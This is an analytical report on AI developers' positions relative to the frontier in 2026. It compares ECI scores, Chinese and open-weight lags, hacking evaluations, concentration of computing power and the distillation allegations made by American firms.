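The next table applies the measures to ten developers, using the best ECI score each had by 16 June 2026. "Months behind" is the time since the frontier passed that score, and "lag at release" is how long after the frontier the developer reached it. All the figures except the scores are simple calculations.

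| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind | Lag at release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 154.3 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
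| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 8.5 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 135.3 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 7.8 |

Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are Chinese, Mistral is French and the rest are American. The number of competitive frontier developers then depends on both the threshold and the measure:

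| Measure | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months behind | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Points behind, converted at 14 a year | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Lag at release | 4 | 7 | 10 |

"Months behind" is the best measure of how capability is distributed on a given day, because it compares what each developer offers that day. Lag at release understates the gap. It puts Mistral within nine months of the frontier based on a model from May 2025, but by June 2026 that model was nearly two years behind the frontier.

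A strict threshold counts only OpenAI and Anthropic. A six-month threshold adds Google, while Meta and xAI miss it by a few days. A nine-month threshold raises the count to eight, because five developers had scores between 151 and 155, a range the frontier crossed in less than a month at the end of 2025. Small differences in either the threshold or the scores could therefore move several companies in or out at once. The 90 percent intervals are also wide. Google's runs from 152.5 to 163.0, which includes OpenAI's score.

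The group of developers near the frontier also changes quickly. On 8 April 2026, the release of Muse Spark raised Meta's best score by 21.5 points from 133.0, set by Llama 4 Maverick. The frontier had passed 133.0 almost nineteen months earlier. Meta would have ranked beside Mistral in a March count, but was among the first five in April. A list from any one date therefore misses companies with the money and staff to return, which matters when judging how secure the leaders are.

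### The count at the end of 2026

By late November, the gap between the leaders was large enough that whether OpenAI and Anthropic counted as peers depended on the measure. Astra reached 166 in early September, so on 30 November OpenAI was just under three months behind by the calendar. Converting its 8-point gap to Fable 5.2 into time, at 14 points a year, gives a lag of almost seven months. Two developers were therefore within three months of the frontier by the calendar measure, but only Anthropic was within even six months by the conversion.

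It is unclear which of these is more accurate. The calendar measure ignores the size of the latest jump, so it would put OpenAI in the same position whether Anthropic had jumped by 2 points or 20. Conversion assumes that OpenAI will need the usual time to close the gap, although a single release could close it. The 174 figure is also one recent estimate, and further benchmark results may change it.

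To be within six months of the frontier on 30 November, the other developers had to beat 161.3, the score GPT-5.5 Pro had reached in April. The threshold for being within nine months was GPT-5.3 Codex's score of 155.9. Google needed to gain 6.2 points on its June score to get within six months, and Meta needed 6.7. The frontier gains about that much in five or six months, so both may have managed it. xAI, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot needed between 1.6 and 4.5 points to be within nine months, much less than the frontier normally gains over that time.

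Another index supports this order. In September, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third. In late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta were in between. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, so these scores can't be compared with the September ones, and they can't be converted into a lead in months.

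A reasonable count for the end of November is therefore two developers within three months of the frontier, two to four within six, and probably about eight within nine. The three- and six-month counts could fall to one if the gap is measured in points instead of months. Mistral is very unlikely to qualify at any threshold, since it would have needed to gain more than 20 points. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could add to the nine-month count.

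### Three companies or a crowd

Commentators give different numbers partly because they count different things. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), a commentary in *Fortune*, calls the frontier largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These are the only companies that have held the ECI record, and the only ones that were within six months of the frontier in June. But a company that once held the record may not be close to the frontier now. Google last held it in December 2025, and by September Artificial Analysis placed Meta above Google.

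Gul argues mainly that dozens of Chinese companies are building competitive models, rather than one or two leading ones. His examples include Meituan, a food-delivery company whose LongCat 2.0 reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within weeks of its release in June 2026. He also cites Xiaomi, whose models came to handle nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic. Traffic depends on price as well as ability, so a popular model can be well behind the frontier. Still, his account fits the count of developers within nine months of the frontier. Three of the eight in June were Chinese, though none of those three was within six months.

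Stanford University's 2026 AI Index makes the field look much tighter. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the world's highest Arena rating in March, at 1,503. ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had the highest Chinese rating, at 1,464, a gap the article puts at 2.7 percent. The article adds that six of the ten highest-rated models were closed rather than open-weight. That is a count of models, and one company can have several in the top ten.

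On the website Arena, people see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. Its ratings work like those in chess. A model rated *d* points above another should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. A 39-point lead implies winning about 56 percent, so voters would have preferred the lower-rated Chinese model's answer in roughly 44 of 100 comparisons.

The 2.7 percent figure is the 39-point gap divided by a rating of 1,464. As with the ECI, the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing any votes. The Next Web compares the 2.7 percent with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those are differences in benchmark scores. The comparison makes the gap seem to have narrowed far more than either measure alone could show.

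Even the 39 points probably understate the difference in what the models can do, because many questions are too easy to reveal it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters cannot tell two models apart on 90 percent of questions and split evenly, while the stronger model wins every vote on the hardest 10 percent. The stronger model then wins 55 percent of all votes, a lead of only 35 points. Voters who cannot check a difficult proof or a long program may also choose the answer that reads better. Arena ratings are good evidence of which chatbot people like, but a developer that is far behind on the hardest work can still have a rating close to the leader's.

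Epoch AI leaves ratings of this kind out of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) because the index's formula needs scores between 0 and 1. The two approaches also give different accounts of which country has led. The Next Web writes that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model on the ECI since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models seven months behind on average.

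## How far behind are Chinese developers and open-weight models?

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months on a combined measure of many tests. On a similar measure, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three to four months. Press reports often confuse these two gaps.

The gap between countries matters for rivalry and treaties between governments, while the gap between open and closed models determines how soon people can run models with a given capability on their own machines, where the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw them. The two gaps overlap because, as Epoch AI points out, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while American companies keep their frontier models closed. The gaps differed more in 2023, when Meta was making open-weight models that were much closer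 to the frontier than Chinese ones. Baichuan-7B, the first Chinese model in Epoch's data, came out in June 2023 and scores 89.8 on the ECI, while Meta's open-weight Llama 2, released a month later, scores 113.1.

### DeepSeek R1 and the six million dollars

The belief that China had caught up dates largely from 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. OpenAI had previewed o1, the model R1 was meant to match, four months earlier, on 12 September 2024, and had released the full version less than seven weeks earlier, on 5 December. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched o1 in competition mathematics and programming. On the broader ECI, R1 scores 139.3, a little below the 141.0 of o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI released eleven days after R1.

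This was very fast by earlier standards. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 on the ECI until May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4 came out. The AI newsletter Interconnects attributes R1's timing to how quickly DeepSeek switched to reasoning models, releasing one before many American companies did. A developer that responds quickly to one new method won't necessarily match the next one as quickly.

The cost attracted more attention than the timing. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model for $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions on theirs. Nvidia, the American chip designer, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

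The $6 million comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the model it later trained further to make R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.58 million. This covered only V3's official training run. It excluded earlier research and trial experiments, as DeepSeek noted, and also salaries, chip purchases and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. It is therefore not comparable to an American company's whole research budget.

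Epoch AI estimates that training R1 still took only 4.0 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4. Epoch's *Open-weight models* also lists a January 2025 newsletter on how R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, which is roughly the ratio between the prices DeepSeek and OpenAI charged for output. But prices also depend on how much profit the seller wants, so the ratio doesn't show that DeepSeek was thirty times more efficient.

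*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but the paper reasonably contrasts R1 with the open models of 2026, which can do many of the coding jobs that earn Anthropic its revenue.

### Seven months, four months and the rule for ties

Epoch measures the Chinese lag by taking the best Chinese model available on each day and finding the last date on which the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and averaged 7. No Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3 in Epoch's data, which runs to December 2025, eight months after o3's release.

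The rule for ties can matter a lot. In the scores behind that calculation, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.2 points below o3, so it had not caught up. After refitting the index to more data, Epoch published scores in May 2026 that put the two models 0.8 points apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 would now count as level with o3, although neither model had changed.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of three months and about 7 index points between January 2023 and October 2025. When it repeated the study for 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found a lag of four months and 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points. The second study used a more generous rule for catching up. Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the resamples.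 An open model could therefore count as having caught up even if the closed one was probably better.

When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, its estimate of the lag rose from four months to six. Part of the difference between the four-month lag for open models and the seven-month lag for Chinese models therefore comes from the definition of catching up. The two figures also cover different periods.

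Epoch gives two reasons its estimate may understate the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train more directly for the public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a similar point about the American lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold models internally for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the article adds two months to the lead. That figure is its author's personal estimate.

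### Cyberattacks

An average over many fields is little help for assessing a particular danger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and compared them with earlier closed models.

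In the first test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

In the second test, the models had to attack a simulated company network by themselves, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, but DeepSeek's lag on the network test must have been longer.

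AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so open models appear to have gained ground. But AISI warns that in April 2026 the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded, and that its results don't predict how soon open models will match them. AISI also measures the lag when the open model is released, which is when the lag is shortest.

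In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the next Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the leading closed models on a version of the ECI built only from hacking tests. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so their results do not establish that the lag grew between July and October.

An old capability can still be dangerous. Epoch also reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Low prices also help attackers. At advertised prices, one run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the cheaper model about 70 times for the same money, though this helps little if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

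### How models can be level and seven months apart

Other comparisons make the gap between the countries look very small. One is the Stanford AI Index's figure of 2.7 percent, which is based on users' votes. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), on the website ChinaTechNews, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous twelve months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent in October.

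A gap in test scores is compatible with almost any gap in time, because it also depends on the test. If two models score 153 and 161 on the ECI, the weaker one is about seven months behind, since the frontier has recently gained about 14 points a year. On an easy test with a difficulty of 125 and a slope of 0.1 (both invented for the example), the ECI formula predicts scores of 94 and 97 percent, which looks like parity. On a hard test with a difficulty of 157 and a slope of 0.2, it predicts 31 and 69 percent.

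Both results describe the same pair of models. Somebody who wants help with emails and short programs would hardly notice the difference and might reasonably choose the cheaper model, while a mathematician with a research problem would notice it immediately. Cloutier and colleagues argue that nobody should use one fixed set of benchmarks to compare models across several years, because hard tests become easy as models improve.

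The hard tests are more informative about whether a leading project could pull away from its rivals. A decisive lead would come from abilities that the followers lack, and easy tests cannot detect those.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In the summer of 2026, many observers thought the gap had almost closed. GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for *agentic* coding, in which a model carries out a programming job by itself over many steps. Then, on 16 July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's largest.

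Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought K3 could cut the gap to "weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Interconnects more cautiously estimated that the gap was now perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine.

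The most careful public check of these claims is *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026). Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested either agentic work or image understanding, and none tested hacking, biology, long documents or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

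The blogger then calculated the lag on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was about 1.5 months behind the American frontier. On the ECI, its provisional score of 155.5 (90 percent interval 153.9 to 158.2) put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. K3 did best on agentic tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index by weight. The ECI also accounts for how hard each benchmark is. These are one person's calculations, and the ECI score rested on the few results available in the first days.

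Even the ECI lag was shorter than the old average of seven months, but it was based on a new model on the day of its release. Fitting smooth trend lines to both countries' best models gave a lag of about six months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, also noted that K3's unofficial ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. So K3 looks like the next step in steady Chinese progress, and the excitement came mainly from the subjects in which it did best.

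All these figures are backward lags, which measure how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current ability. Scaling01 also estimated a forward lag, the time Chinese developers would need to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and which Scaling01 estimated to have an ECI score of 161. Moonshot's trend would reach that score in late December 2026, a lag of 8.6 months, and the trend for all Chinese developers would reach it in March 2027, a lag of 11 months. The backward lag could not show this because no Chinese model was yet close to Mythos Preview. Whether a leader could turn its lead into a lasting advantage depends more on the forward lag, although that is a forecast and much less certain.

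Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, produced another estimate in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used METR's measure of the length of task that models can complete, and calculated that open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. It also estimated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would mean that the gap was closing. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, but the report's result agrees with Epoch's.

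Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently been months behind on the ECI. She argues that people confuse the frontier with China's other strengths, such as its electricity supply or the spread of its open models. Seven of the ten models developers used most on the OpenRouter marketplace in August were Chinese open-weight models, and this popularity adds to the impression that China has caught up.

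### Where "up to nine months" came from

In November, by contrast, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and linked this to American restrictions on computing power and new defences against *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs. The article doesn't attribute the nine-month figure to any of the organisations it cites, so the figure deserves some caution.

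Reuters, one of these organisations, did not estimate the gap in its report, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Reuters's anonymous sources said that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5 and might not release the model until 2027. They also said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all access to overseas computing power.

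Tom's Hardware also cites Epoch for a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 and presents it as a difference in general intelligence, but Epoch's figure for GLM-5.3 covered only hacking. The article's nine-month figure is a journalist's projection, not a measurement. It estimates what the gap will be if the new defences slow Chinese developers further, and the article gives no named source or calculation for it. The article cites the news site The Information for DeepSeek's difficulties with the defences and Bloomberg for excess computing capacity in Asia, but neither for the nine months.

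A gap of that size is still possible. Suppose the frontier advances steadily and a developer's new models are always three months behind it when released. If the developer releases a model every six months, its lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag grows to fifteen months and averages nine. Moonshot's feared delay would therefore add about three months to its average lag. Smaller updates between major releases would reduce the lag, and Moonshot has already released one, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

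The gap can also widen without any delay by Chinese developers. If Moonshot had kept gaining the 13.8 points a year that scaling01 estimates, its July score of 155.5 would have risen to about 161 by the end of November. scaling01 estimates the same level for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, so Moonshot would have reached it almost eight months later. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just scored 174, and that 13-point gap equals about eleven months of progress at the frontier's usual rate. Most of the widening would then come from Anthropic's jump, and another company's next release could show whether others can repeat it.

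Direct evidence from these weeks is thin and partly contradictory. On the Artificial Analysis index, Mozilla found the best open model only three points behind the leader at the start of September, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind Fable 5.2 in late November. Part of this apparent widening comes from a change in the index's method, since Chinese models did worse on some of the new tests. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro only 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models and reports that it matched one American model within 93 days. However, that comparison uses a different and little-known index, and matching one American model isn't the same as reaching the frontier.

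The table collects the main figures. Only the rows that use the same measure and the same rule are comparable with one another.

| Date | Measure | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | ECI, Chinese against American | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI, open against closed | 3 months, 7 points | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | ECI, open against closed | 4 months (6 by the strict rule), 8 points | Epoch AI |
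| March 2026 | Arena votes, Chinese against American | 2.7%, or 39 rating points | Stanford AI Index |
| June 2026 | Performance gap, Chinese against American | 6% | Bloomberg Intelligence, in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* |
| July 2026 | Hacking tests, two open models against closed | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 against American | 1.5 months | scaling01 |
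| July 2026 | Provisional ECI, Kimi K3 against American | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| September 2026 | Length of task, open against closed | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| October 2026 | Hacking version of the ECI, open against closed | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| November 2026 | Projection, Chinese against American | up to 9 months | Tom's Hardware |

Chinese developers were most likely still about half a year behind in the autumn of 2026. 80,000 Hours similarly estimated the lag at six and a half months. The claim that the gap had grown by the end of November is plausible, but so far it is based more on reported delays and one strong American model than on a measured change in the lag.

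### Are Chinese developers closing their models?

If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their models' parameters, the Chinese and open-weight gaps would diverge again. Chinese developers could stay six months behind while the best open-weight model fell further behind.

Alibaba has gone furthest towards closed releases. It sold access to Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max that September without releasing their parameters, and Tom's Hardware reports that the larger Qwen 4 is also closed. Alibaba still releases smaller models openly. Moonshot has not followed Alibaba, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in the world in late November. Z.ai and DeepSeek released the parameters of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro respectively. One large company and several start-ups have therefore taken different approaches, and there is no general move towards closed releases.

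However, developers of open-weight models face commercial pressure to stop releasing their weights. 80,000 Hours notes that it is very hard to make money from models anyone can download, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. In the United States, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, but a year later it offered its much stronger Muse Spark only as a service.

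Open release spreads control of the largest models mainly to those with the hardware to run them. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for running the model needs at least 64 specialised chips. Mozilla says most of the people who hold the model can't run it. On Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top model, and the best one for a single chip was 23 points below. Companies and governments can run the strongest open models, which are months behind the frontier. People with one ordinary graphics card wait longer, though Epoch estimated in August 2025 that they get the frontier's performance within a year.

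## How independent are these developers of one another?

Eight developers were within nine months of the frontier in June 2026, but they may not all be independent of one another. Some rent computing power from their competitors, nearly all rely on the same few chip suppliers, and American developers accuse several Chinese ones of training on American models' answers. Each of these ties could let someone slow a developer down.

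### The effective number of competitors

A simple count of companies gives a tiny one the same weight as a giant. Economists correct for this with the *effective number of competitors*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. If four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. Dividing 1 by 0.30 gives about 3.3, so the market is about as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal companies. The result would be 4 if the four companies were equal, and about 1.06 if one had 97 percent of the market and the others had 1 percent each.

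Computing power is a good place to apply the formula because every developer needs it and usable estimates exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX bought.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent interval | Share of the five |
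|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 10% |

These shares give an effective number of about 4.5. The intervals are wide, but the number would still be 3.6 with DeepMind at the top of its range and the other four at the bottom of theirs. No American developer had most of the computing power.

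The estimate leaves out Chinese developers because Epoch, which knows the American industry better, had not yet covered them when it published *AI Chip Users* (2026). It also combines the chips that developers use for research with those they use to answer customers' questions. OpenAI divided its capacity roughly evenly between the two in 2025.

A bigger problem is that the formula treats the five developers as independent, although Google supplies much of Anthropic's computing power. This makes 4.5 too high as a count of developers that could carry on without the others' help. Counting Anthropic and DeepMind as one would lower the effective number to 3.1, but that would overstate Anthropic's dependence on Google, since it also rents computing power from Amazon.

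### Who owns and makes the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are part of companies that own enormous numbers of chips, but both labs have to share those chips with the rest of their company.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

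If 5 million H100-equivalents was a quarter of the world's total, the total was about 20 million, and the five developers in the table were using about 30 percent of it. Most of the rest went to other cloud customers and to products such as advertising and search. Google owned about four times as much computing power as Anthropic used. A company in that position could change how it allocates its chips to improve its own models or harm those of a developer that rents from it.

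Renting computing capacity has probably increased the number of competing frontier developers so far. Anthropic could hardly have reached the frontier if it had first needed to build its own data centres, and chip owners have been willing to rent to competitors. SpaceX, for example, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, although SpaceXAI competes with both.

The chips come from even fewer companies. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. A supplier with more than half of a market adds more than 0.25 to the sum of squared market shares, so the effective number of chip suppliers must be below four, however many small ones there are. If the largest supplier had 70 percent of the market, the effective number would be at most about two.

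Google is the main exception to developers' reliance on Nvidia. It designs its own chips, called TPUs, which provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic can rent TPUs too, so neither company depends on Nvidia as heavily as OpenAI does. But Nvidia and Google both rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make their most advanced chips, so a developer that switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on factories in Taiwan.

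Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, about as much as Anthropic alone was using. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would raise China's share to about 8 percent, and the top of the range would raise it to about 13 percent. Neither share includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

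### Shareholders who are also suppliers

The cloud companies are also shareholders in the developers they supply. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic.

A stake in a competitor changes a company's incentives even if it gives the company no control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google owned 10 percent of Anthropic and a customer worth $100 in profit moved from Gemini to Claude. Google would lose $100 in profit but gain $10 through its stake, plus something from renting Anthropic the chips to serve that customer. Google would still prefer to keep the customer, but it would have less reason to compete for them and less reason to want Anthropic to fail.

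Minority stakes are weak evidence that two developers act as one, because a minority shareholder who dislikes a developer's decision can usually only complain or sell. The stakes matter more when the shareholder also supplies the developer's computing power, because it can then raise its price or decline to renew the contract.

### How distillation works

A developer that distils a model sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the good answers, and trains a weaker "student" on them. The training adjusts the student's parameters to make each word of the teacher's answers more likely. This is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid to discover how to produce such answers. Written-out reasoning is especially valuable because it gives the student the steps as well as the result. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write exercises for it.

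Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competing systems, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

The best public evidence comes from Chinese researchers themselves. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers reported in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

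An earlier Reuters review found similar work by military researchers. C4ISRNET's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reports that members of one army unit had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks.

These documents show beyond reasonable doubt that Chinese organisations distil American models. But most of the examples involve small or specialised models, so they reveal little about how much distillation contributed to the strongest Chinese models.

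### What American developers allege

Outsiders cannot inspect the evidence behind the allegations about the leading Chinese developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

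Anthropic said it had identified the three companies through IP addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure they used and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. It said the metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) notes that Google and OpenAI made similar accusations against Chinese companies the same month.

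The reported numbers then grew. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic alleged that people linked to Alibaba had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges. These counts don't show how fast the practice grew, because they cover different periods and companies, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

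The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a developer gained, because a few thousand well-chosen answers can teach a model more than millions of ordinary ones. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are only about 1 percent of the February total, but 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project.

In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said Moonshot had an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credited its own changes to the model's architecture. Some experts doubted Fable could be K3's main source, because Anthropic had released it only shortly before (Hamit, 2026,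 *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

Chinese officials told US officials in July that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

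Anthropic has an interest in the American interpretation. It supports export controls on chips, and it argues that rapid Chinese progress depends significantly on copied capabilities and so doesn't prove that the controls have failed. Its records are still useful evidence, but its interest is a reason to separate the well-supported claim that distillation happened from the claim that distillation explains most Chinese progress, which is not well supported.

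The delays of late 2026 are a partial test of independence, since a developer that depends heavily on distillation should slow down when it loses access to the models it learns from. Anonymous sources told Reuters that better safeguards had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, The Business Times reported. One source said Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta because data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become hard to get. That fits poorly with Moonshot's denial, although the denial was specifically about K3. It also suggests that Moonshot relies on access to some strong American model rather than on any one company.

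The test is far from perfect because the safeguards only partly explain the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and the company still released GLM-5.4 in late November by improving the design of an existing model.

### Export controls on rented chips

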